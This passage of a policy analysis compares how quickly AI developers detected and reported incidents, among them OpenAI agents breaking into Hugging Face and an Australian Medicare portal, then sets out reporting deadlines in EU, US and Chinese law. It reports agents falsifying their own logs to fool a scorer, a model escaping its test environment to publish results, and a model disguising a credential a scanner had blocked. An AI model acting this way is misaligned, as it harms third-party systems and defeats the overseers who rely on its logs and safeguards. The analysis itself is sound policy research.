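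The takeover of that server probably qualified as an incident under the control-based definition in the US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. It happened more than five days before the attack on Hugging Face. It is less clear what a notice then would have achieved. OpenAI knew of no outside victim, and a message that some test agents had misbehaved on an internal server would have given Hugging Face little to act on, so the useful response was to keep the tests switched off.

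The start date of the break-in is also debatable. On 26 May, agents used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users to create files on the platform, though OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. Hugging Face waited 55 days for a notice if the count starts on 26 May, 12 days if it starts on 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet, and nine if it starts when they entered Hugging Face's servers.

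### Five weeks of corrections

OpenAI's first public statement was quick but partly misleading. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described one of the two models as "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon be using it. On 28 July it explained that the model was an internal research prototype it had never planned to release. The same update disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services, which the first statement had not mentioned. OpenAI said it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly, but it has not given the dates of those notices.

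Further updates followed on 29 July and at a security conference on 5 August. The full report appeared on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI recognised its own role. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on the conference talk, puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July, but the full report gives 17 July. Under a rule with a 24-hour limit, a one-day discrepancy could decide whether a notice was late.

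Outsiders have checked what the agents did more thoroughly than what OpenAI did. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues also studied some events from late June, but OpenAI's investigation was outside their scope. They took no payment and had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that the report discloses any important removals. The dates of the alert (19 July) and the recognition (20 July) therefore rest mostly on OpenAI's own account. Hugging Face's published notice confirms the general order of events, but not the times of events inside OpenAI.

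The agents may also have damaged part of the record. Wijk and colleagues found that many of them researched ways to alter the logs of their own actions because they expected an automatic scorer to read the logs. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale. That probably changes little about the dates of this attack. But a final report to another government would depend on the same kind of logs, so it should state whether the agent could have edited them.

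### The Australian Medicare portal

The break-in at an Australian agency is closer to what an AI accord would cover, because a company in one country had to tell another country's government. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read internal files and created a small test file on the server. The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

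Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows the case through emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent got in at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave when he announced the breach in New York. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) and others report a delay of 84 days, which is the time from Albanese's date to OpenAI's email of 10 September. The delay is 83 days if both dates are in Australian time.

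| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the break-in | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| The email waits in an inbox | 10 to 11 September | 1 |
| The agency checks the claim | 11 to 15 September | 4 |
| The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 15 to about 19 September | 4 |
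| The government prepares to announce it | About 19 to 24 September | 5 |

The public therefore learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. A hearing on the case followed on 6 October.

Detection took more than half of that time, and the victim played no part in it. Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). Routine monitoring missed the breach at the time, and OpenAI found it only by going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* links that review partly to the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the visit to the Medicare portal might never have come to light.

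The next 29 days are harder to defend. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could send the Australians a full report, and now accepts that it should have passed on its early findings. The five-paragraph email it eventually sent described what the model had done, which files it had read and what it had left alone, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Checking that the agent had not touched patient records may have taken weeks, but OpenAI probably knew the rest by mid-August. On 12 August it could truthfully have sent a notice saying "we are still checking whether it reached personal data".

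The delay also left the portal exposed to anyone else who found the flaw. The agency began repairs around 14 September, so for about a month OpenAI knew of a flaw in a foreign government's website that the website's owner did not. By contrast, when responders discovered a flaw in a supplier's software on 5 July, OpenAI told the supplier within a day. The August review was working through a mass of old runs and may have turned up many cases at once, so the two situations are not fully comparable. Still, the July case shows that OpenAI had a habit of reporting software flaws early and did not follow it here.

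### What happened to the email

OpenAI sent the email at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, takes security reports from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message 35.5 hours after it arrived. The agency confirmed the flaw after the weekend, on Tuesday 15 September, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, the same day. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email.

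According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, twelve days after the company had offered a briefing. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and later said Altman had not mentioned the matter. Even a government with a hotline can receive its most important notice in a public inbox, under the heading of a "security vulnerability". The nuclear convention's round-the-clock contact points exist to keep notices from being lost in this way.

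The documents also show that staff in Canberra feared OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. An accord could settle in advance who may publish what and when, so that a receiving government does not spend its first days guessing at the sender's press plans.

The company wrote directly to the foreign agency, and the American government does not appear in the tabled sequence of events up to the agency's confirmation of the flaw. An accord between governments would add Washington to the process, and that extra step could easily have made the notice even later, unless the accord let firms warn a victim directly while the official notice was on its way.

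Albanese called the breach "unacceptable" and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers. Those laws may punish a break-in, but a firm that expects prosecution for its agent's actions has another reason to finish its investigation before telling anyone.

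### Anthropic, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

Sources give fewer dates for other cases. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If the earliest break-in was in April, Anthropic disclosed it 91 to 120 days later. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May, three to five months earlier. Jose and Thomas mention a similar disclosure by Meta but give no date.

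The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident during test runs between 25 and 28 July. The incident became public on 4 and 5 August, seven to eleven days after the runs.

| Case | Beginning | Recognition by whoever ran the agent | Notice to the victim | Notice to a government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July from the victim; from OpenAI unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
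| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, read on 11 September | Same email, because the victim was a government agency | 24 September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25 to 28 July | Unknown | Unknown | The institute is itself a government body | 4 to 5 August |

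Only the total delay is visible for the Anthropic and Google cases and for the visa applications that an Anthropic model filed in May and August.

### Where the time went

Detection was the longest stage in both OpenAI cases. In the Hugging Face case, the alert came 199 hours after the agents first extracted data. Recognition took another 12 to 36 hours, depending on when the two companies compared notes on 20 July, and the notice to the victim came in the same conversation. Detection therefore made up between 85 and 94 percent of the delay. In the Medicare case, detection took at most 54 of the 83 days, or 65 percent, and most of the remaining time passed because OpenAI chose to finish investigating before it wrote. Sending the messages took almost no time in either case.

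On the day OpenAI recognised its role in the Hugging Face attack, it told the victim, and it told the public the next day. After the Medicare discovery, it waited at least 29 days to notify Australia. One likely reason is that Hugging Face had already gone public and had the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI had nothing to gain from silence. OpenAI also needed Hugging Face's help to cancel the stolen credentials. Australia had noticed nothing, and OpenAI needed nothing from it. Similarly, the Soviet government disclosed the Chernobyl accident in 1986 after Swedish researchers had traced the radiation. Two cases from one company are thin evidence, and the Australian one arose during a much larger review, but the pattern fits the incentives. A firm has more reason to give notice quickly when the victim can already see the harm, although victims who can't see it need the notice most.

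OpenAI has since set itself shorter limits. Software that reads its models' reasoning is to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. If the staff on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This resembles the health regulations' idea of treating an unfinished assessment as a finding that something is wrong, but it leads to a pause instead of a notice. OpenAI also plans to clarify who may notify affected parties "where appropriate", but its description of the plan sets no deadline for doing so and does not mention governments.

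OpenAI claims that this monitoring, had it been running in July, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, and a pause at that point would have removed any need for a notice. But OpenAI also writes that it improved the monitor after its investigation, specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the attack, so the monitor may not recognise the next incident.

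## Gradual changes in model behaviour and how trends are reported

Investigators can usually use logs to find the minute when an agent broke into a server, but a model that gradually becomes a little more flattering or a little less accurate leaves no such record, because nobody would report any single answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have between them published accounts of three slow-developing problems. The first two endangered no other state, so they are poor guides to what governments should tell each other, but they show fairly precisely how long a firm can take to notice a change.

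### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. It also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Developers train a model partly by rewarding answers that score well on several signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

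The automated tests before release generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they did not name flattery, and some worried more about its tone and style. OpenAI relied on its measurements over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

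OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday they began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. Late on 29 April OpenAI published a statement about the update on its website, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

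OpenAI recognised the problem three days after the release began, which is quick. Testers had felt uneasy earlier, on a date that OpenAI does not give. A deadline counted from the first warning would have started then, before any user had seen the model. It would also have given firms a reason to stop asking testers for impressions, since failing to report a vague remark could put them in breach.

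OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Anyone outside the company who noticed odd answers that weekend therefore had no announced release to connect them with.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic took weeks to recognise a problem in the software that runs its Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces it to three faults. The first began on 5 August 2025 and at first sent about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. The second began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in the code that picks the next word, began on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the first fault much worse. In the worst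 hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer still passes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine traffic change.

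The problem looked much worse on some services than on others. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18 percent, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004 percent. A government agency that used Claude through Google would have had almost no chance of noticing the problem.

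It is uncertain when Anthropic recognised the problem. In its September account, Anthropic writes that rising complaints led it to open an investigation by late August. IsDown's *Model output quality* (2025), a copy of the company's status notices, dates one notice to 9 September. In that notice, Anthropic wrote that it had opened an incident "last week", which points to the first week of September.

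Anthropic's notice of 9 September reported two issues, both resolved. Three days later, its *Model output quality* (2025) added that the second also affected another model, Opus 3. The full account of 17 September lists three faults, and the fix for the first was still reaching Amazon's customers. None of this suggests bad faith, but a government that had closed the case on 9 September would have done so too early. A reporting state should probably not be able to declare a slow-developing incident over in its first notice.

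### The long-running model of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is closer to what an AI accord would cover. The company had given staff limited use of an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it got past the limits of its test environment and published results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only inside the company. In another it disguised a login credential after a security scanner had blocked it.

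OpenAI withdrew the public post quickly, but outsiders had already seen the results and built on them. The content, a faster way to train a small language model, was harmless. If it had been a working attack tool, the withdrawal would have come too late.

OpenAI paused internal use because of incidents like these, none of which its existing tests had predicted. Its safeguards had judged one action at a time, but in a long task each action can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. The company built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session. When it replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be minor, but no outsider appears to have checked that judgement.

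OpenAI gives no date for any incident or for the pause. Its account, published on 20 July 2026, says that it had begun restoring access "several weeks" earlier, so the pause must have come before then. That same day, OpenAI's investigators linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The account does not mention that attack and reports no serious circumvention since the model's return.

### How far apart the starting points lie

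| Possible starting point | GPT-4o update | Faults in Claude | Long-running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | Before the release, date unknown | Early August, from users | Unknown |
| Beginning | 24 April (day 0) | 5 August (day 0) | Unknown |
| Sharp worsening | None | 29 August (day 24) | Unknown |
| Recognition | 27 April (day 3) | Late August or first week of September (about day 20 to 33) | Unknown |
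| First corrective step | 27 April, late at night (day 3) | 2 September (day 28) | Pause, date unknown |
| Statement on the developer's website | 29 April (day 5) | 9 September (day 35) | 20 July 2026 |

The dated starting points span five days for GPT-4o and 35 days for Claude. For Claude, a 24-hour deadline counted from the start of the fault would have expired on 6 August, when the fault affected fewer than 1% of requests and Anthropic did not know about it. Counted from when Anthropic recognised the fault, the deadline would have expired between late August and the second week of September, though the exact date is unclear even from Anthropic's own accounts.

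Like an automatic halt, the corrective step is easy to date. An accord could start the reporting deadline when a firm withdraws, pauses or restricts a model because of how it has behaved. The long-running model would then have become reportable when it was paused, even though it was unclear when the problem began. But the notice would arrive when the firm was already dealing with the problem, and firms would be tempted to put off a withdrawal or describe it as routine maintenance.

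### Reporting a rise in minor events

European law on medical devices allows a gradual problem to be reported without identifying when it began. Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires manufacturers to send a trend report when minor events become more frequent or more severe. A single skin rash from an adhesive patch is not reportable, but a clear increase in rashes can be. The increase must be statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would plausibly produce. It must also be able to change the balance between the device's benefits and risks, and the resulting risk must be unacceptable or threaten to become so.

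The manufacturer must write down in advance how often it expects such events, how it will test for an increase and over what period. This prevents it from choosing a convenient method after seeing bad results, although it still sets the expected rate itself. Article 88 sets no deadline in days.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together representatives of the EU's member states, drafted *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025). The document asks manufacturers to count events worldwide, because a rise may be too small to detect in any one country, and to send the same report to the authorities in every European country where events occurred. Follow-up reports can correct the stated cause or add affected devices. Manufacturers send the final report after taking corrective measures, which count as effective when, for example, the number of events has fallen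 below the threshold and no new countries are affected. A manufacturer that encounters an unforeseen kind of event has to analyse it, estimate its rate and count such events from then on.

The draft also says that a manufacturer should send its first trend report only after a preliminary analysis, with any information on the possible cause and a judgement on whether the risk is acceptable. That delay probably does little harm when the trend is in skin rashes, but it could remove most of the benefit of a trend report on an AI model. Complaints about Anthropic's models were rising weeks before its engineers understood why, and the rise was the only useful thing the company could have reported in August. The nuclear convention of 1986 is a better precedent here because it accepts an assumed cause.

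The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of Article 88. In draft guidelines, the European Commission (2025) noted that the Act does not require anyone to report incidents that are not "serious". If a chatbot's medical advice got slightly worse every week without causing a serious incident, its developer would not have to report it under the Act, but the maker of an AI tool approved as a medical device might have to send a trend report. The device rules may change. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on a reform on 3 December 2026.

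### Adding up small incidents with one cause

EU cybersecurity law takes a simpler approach that needs no statistics. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) applies to cloud services, data centres, social networks and similar firms. Under its Article 4, incidents that are individually too small to report count as one significant incident if they meet three tests:

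- They have occurred at least twice within six months.
- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Together they have caused, or could cause, a direct financial loss to the firm of more than €500,000 or 5 percent of its annual turnover, whichever is lower.

For a firm with a turnover of €8 million, the limit is €400,000. If one misconfigured server causes losses of €150,000 in January, again in March and again in May, the total reaches €450,000 and the firm has to report in May. The reporting deadline runs from when the firm is "aware" of a significant incident, which the regulation explains as having reasonable certainty after a first assessment. The third loss therefore determines the deadline for reporting all three, and nobody has to decide when the series began.

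The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets a parallel rule for banks and other financial firms, with the same six-month period and the same test of cause. Its last test differs because the incidents together must meet the usual criteria for a major incident, which include the number of customers affected as well as financial impact. Firms must also check for such series every month, so a series should not go unnoticed for much longer than a month. If a firm does not know when an incident began, it measures the duration from detection or, if it learns that the incident began earlier, from the first trace in its logs. The same method would be sensible for the start date in a final report under an AI accord.

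The incidents with OpenAI's long-running model fit the first two tests quite well, since there were at least two and they had the same apparent cause, the model's tendency to work around restrictions. They would almost certainly have failed the third, because OpenAI lost little. The firm's loss is a poor measure when the possible victims are abroad, so an accord would need another measure, such as the number of outside systems the agents reached.

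A rule that adds up incidents by cause is hard to apply to the Claude faults. Users experienced a single decline in quality, but it had three causes, and nobody could say which complaints belonged together until engineers had found those causes. Such a rule works only after some diagnosis, while a trend report needs only a count.

### A trend trigger in numbers

Suppose a firm's software checks 10,000 randomly chosen answers a day for minor errors and finds 100 on average. The count will vary even if nothing is wrong. If the errors are independent, it will typically vary by about the square root of the average, which is 10 here, so 92 one day and 109 the next would be unremarkable.

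Now assume that a fault like the first one in Claude affects 0.8 percent of requests, or 80 of the checked answers, and that one in ten of those contains an error the software can spot. The daily average rises from 100 to 108, a change smaller than the ordinary variation. The table shows how four possible triggers would perform. The last column uses 24 days because the Claude fault lasted that long before it suddenly grew.

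| Trigger | False alarms a year | Average wait for a true alarm | Chance of an alarm within 24 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 110 errors in a day | 54 | 2.5 days | Over 99% |
| More than 120 errors in a day | 8 | 9 days | 95% |
| More than 130 errors in a day | 0.6 | 57 days | 34% |
| More than 753 errors in a week | 1.2 | 13 days | 90% |

Each step up in the daily threshold removes most of the false alarms and multiplies the delay. At 130 the firm would probably miss the fault until it grew. The weekly count does better because random variation partly cancels out over seven days while the extra errors keep adding up. It gives about one false alarm a year, against eight for the daily threshold of 120, and takes only about four days longer to detect the fault. If a sudden deterioration affected 16 percent of requests for a whole day, the daily count would average 260, and even the strictest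 daily trigger would fire that day. A firm could sensibly use both the weekly trigger and the daily threshold of 130.

A real firm would track many kinds of error. With 20 kinds, the weekly trigger would produce about 24 false alarms a year, too many to pass to a foreign government. The firm could recheck each alarm by having its software examine 100,000 answers the next day. It would normally expect 1,000 errors in that sample, and would confirm the alarm only if there were more than 1,050. False alarms across all 20 kinds would then fall to a little over one a year, and the average wait would grow from 13 days to about 17. A 24-hour deadline could start when the alarm is confirmed.

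On those figures, the other government would hear on about day 18, whereas Anthropic's customers could read the notice of 9 September on day 35. This estimate assumes that the software can detect one in ten of the affected answers, but Anthropic's explanation of why its evaluations failed suggests that the true share may have been lower. If it were one in forty, the weekly trigger would take more than three months on average to fire.

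The baseline matters as much as the threshold. If the firm declared that 108 errors a day were normal and set its weekly threshold to match, the fault would set off the trigger no more often than chance does. An accord could guard against this by requiring firms to file their baselines with their own government before releasing a model. A moving baseline is also risky. If errors rose by 1 percent a week, a typical week would cross the threshold in about two months against a fixed baseline. If the firm instead compared each week with the average of the four before, a typical week would look only 2.5 percent too high and would never cross the threshold, even though errors would have risen by 68 percent after a year. But a fixed baseline goes out of date whenever the firm replaces the model, so the best compromise may be to fix it for each version and compare every new version with the last.

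A reporting trigger could have caught the GPT-4o problem only if someone had been counting flattering answers, which OpenAI's release tests did not do. The MDCG's rule for unforeseen events would help only if such a problem happened again.

Trend triggers also work poorly for rare events, the ones another government would most want to hear about. Suppose a firm normally sees two cases a month in which an agent tries to get around its restrictions. A threshold of six in a month would give one false alarm in five years, but if the true rate doubled to four, the trigger would take almost five months on average to fire. The adding-up rule is quicker for such events, because a second case with the same apparent cause is enough to make the first one count. The rule's six-month window is probably too short for agents, since a firm that reviews its logs late may find the second case long after the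 first. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only by searching old runs.

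## Reporting deadlines in European, American and Chinese law

A government usually learns of an AI incident from the firm involved. If its law gives firms 15 days to report, the government may have nothing to tell another state for that long, even if an AI accord sets a shorter deadline. Rules in the European Union, the United States and China give firms between one hour and 15 days to report incidents. The rules also differ in which incidents they cover, which matters at least as much for an accord as the deadlines do.

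### Which rules apply, and since when

The European Union has three relevant sets of rules. Article 73 of the AI Act, its main law on AI, applies only to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Its start date was 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an annotated copy of the text. But a few days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. As a result, few firms may have to report anything under Article 73 before those dates.

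Under separate rules in the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets specific deadlines, and firms can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 firms would have these duties, according to their statement at the start of Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

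NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive of 2022, covers the networks of hospitals, energy companies, cloud providers and similar organisations. If an AI agent escapes, the directive therefore mostly binds the agent's victims rather than its developer. Member states had to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024, and many were late.

No US federal law specifically requires AI firms to report safety incidents, but three states have passed laws that do. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All three laws apply to "frontier developers", firms that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections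 in SB 53* (2026) lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026. Firms rarely publish how much computing they use, so that list was probably incomplete even then.

In 2022, Congress passed a general law on cyber incidents, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report, but the duty begins only when a final rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, takes effect. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule.

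China's deadlines are the shortest. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*. They apply to every network operator in the country, including state bodies, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*. PwC's *China's cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026) gives the deadlines as one to four hours for more serious incidents. The measures are usually summarised as giving operators of critical infrastructure one hour and most other organisations four. The office that receives a report then has an hour or less to pass the most serious ones on to Beijing.

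| Rule | Trigger | Starting point | First report due | Later reports | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | Awareness of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | A complete report, no date | Formally since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident involving a leading general-purpose model | Awareness that the model was involved | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cyber breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Every four weeks; final within 60 days of resolution | Voluntary, since 2025 |
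| EU NIS2 directive | Significant incident at a covered organisation | Awareness of the incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | On request; final one month after the fuller notice | Through national laws |
| California SB 53 | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Optional | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 for imminent danger to life | Optional | From 1 January 2027 |
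| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 for imminent danger to life | Optional | From 1 January 2027 |
| US CIRCIA | Serious cyber incident at critical infrastructure | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Whenever important facts change | Only once a final rule takes effect |
| Chinese measures | Harm to networks, systems or data above a set severity | Discovery | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 for most others | Full analysis within 30 days of the end of the response | Since November 2025 |

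### What a firm has to report

The text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the other two states copied the list almost word for word:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury follows.
- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
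- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury follows.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In the opening hypothetical case, an agent spent days probing hospital servers in another country but hurt nobody. A Californian firm in that position would probably not have to report the incident. The deception clause might apply if the agent had hidden its escape, but the firm could argue that the escape happened during a test, or that probing a server does not show a higher risk of mass death.

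The 24-hour rule for imminent danger applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have happened. If an escaped agent was about to shut down a hospital's ventilators but had not yet hurt anyone, the rule would probably not apply. The notice goes to whichever law enforcement or public safety agency is "appropriate", which could be a city police force.

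The European code covers much more. Its five-day limit applies to "serious cybersecurity breaches", which include cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. A firm must report such a breach even if nobody is injured, and also if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the breach. In the invented case, the firm recognised its agent at 02:00 on Wednesday, so its report would have been due by 02:00 the following Monday.

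Article 73 of the AI Act is less useful here because it covers only high-risk systems, and a coding agent under test is not usually one. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, firms in areas with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure under NIS2, would use Article 73 only for violations of fundamental rights and report everything else under the sector's rules. The draft guidance also does not cover the most capable general-purpose models, so their developers have only the code for guidance.

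China's measures don't mention AI separately, but their definition of an incident is broad enough to include many AI incidents. DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) summarises it as an event that harms networks, information systems or their data and has negative effects on the nation, society or the economy. The cause may be an attack, a human error, a vulnerability, or a defect or failure in software or hardware. If an AI agent wiped the records of a hospital in Shanghai, the hospital would have to report it within hours, whether the agent was Chinese or American. Clifford Chance's *China released the Administrative Measures on the Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) notes that the deadline depends on the severity of the incident. The least serious incidents need not be reported.

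It is much less clear whether a Chinese developer would have to report its own agent for damaging networks abroad, because the negative effects in the definition are most naturally read as effects on China. A Chinese agent that read files in an American ministry without disturbing anything in China might therefore not have to be reported to the Chinese authorities. An American agent that did the same in a Chinese ministry would not have to be reported to California, because it injured nobody. These are the incidents a US–China accord would exist to cover. The victim's government would probably hear of the incident first, from the victim, and would have to ask the other government about it.

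Nearly all of these rules, including the AI Act, do not cover gradual changes in a model's behaviour. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content they discover, without setting a deadline in hours, but that duty concerns individual outputs.

### When the deadline starts to run

California and New York differ on how sure a firm must be that an incident has occurred before it has to report it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed California's 15-day deadline, but the legislature wanted something stricter. They agreed on a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report that begins when a firm reasonably believes an incident has occurred. California's law and Hochul's proposal required a report only once an incident had definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

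Reasonable belief is the more important of the two changes. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours can run from the moment the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". A court can examine what the firm's staff knew on a given day, which makes it harder for a cautious legal department to put off the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. New York also lets the 72 hours run from a "determination" that an incident has occurred, but this adds little because a firm will nearly always have reason to believe that one has occurred before it makes a determination. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits the determination trigger.

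California's deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident". A firm might discover a break-in one day and learn a week later that somebody was injured, and the law does not specify which discovery starts the deadline period. An analysis of the bill for the California Assembly instead describes the limit as 15 days from the incident itself. If a firm discovers an incident late, the two readings could produce deadlines months apart.

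The AI Act sets both an open-ended deadline and a fixed one. According to *Article 73*, the European Commission's official copy of the current text, a provider must report "immediately" once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any event within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. A provider that establishes the link on day two is therefore late if it waits until day 15, and one that never establishes it must still report. The fixed limit avoids the vagueness of the 1971 agreement, but 15 days is far too long for an agent that is spreading.

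Article 73 also indirectly encourages early reporting. A provider must tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause, so engineers who want to take a faulty system apart have a reason to report quickly. An accord that borrowed this clause would need to exempt emergency containment, because a firm might have to alter its systems at once to stop an escaped agent.

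The European code counts from the day the firm becomes aware that its *model* was involved, so time spent detecting the incident and searching for its source does not count towards the limit. If hospitals publish details of an attack by an unknown agent and the developer takes three weeks to connect it with its own tests, the five days begin after those three weeks. To shorten this delay, the code asks firms to follow police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to give outsiders a way to report incidents to them.

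### Reports after the first

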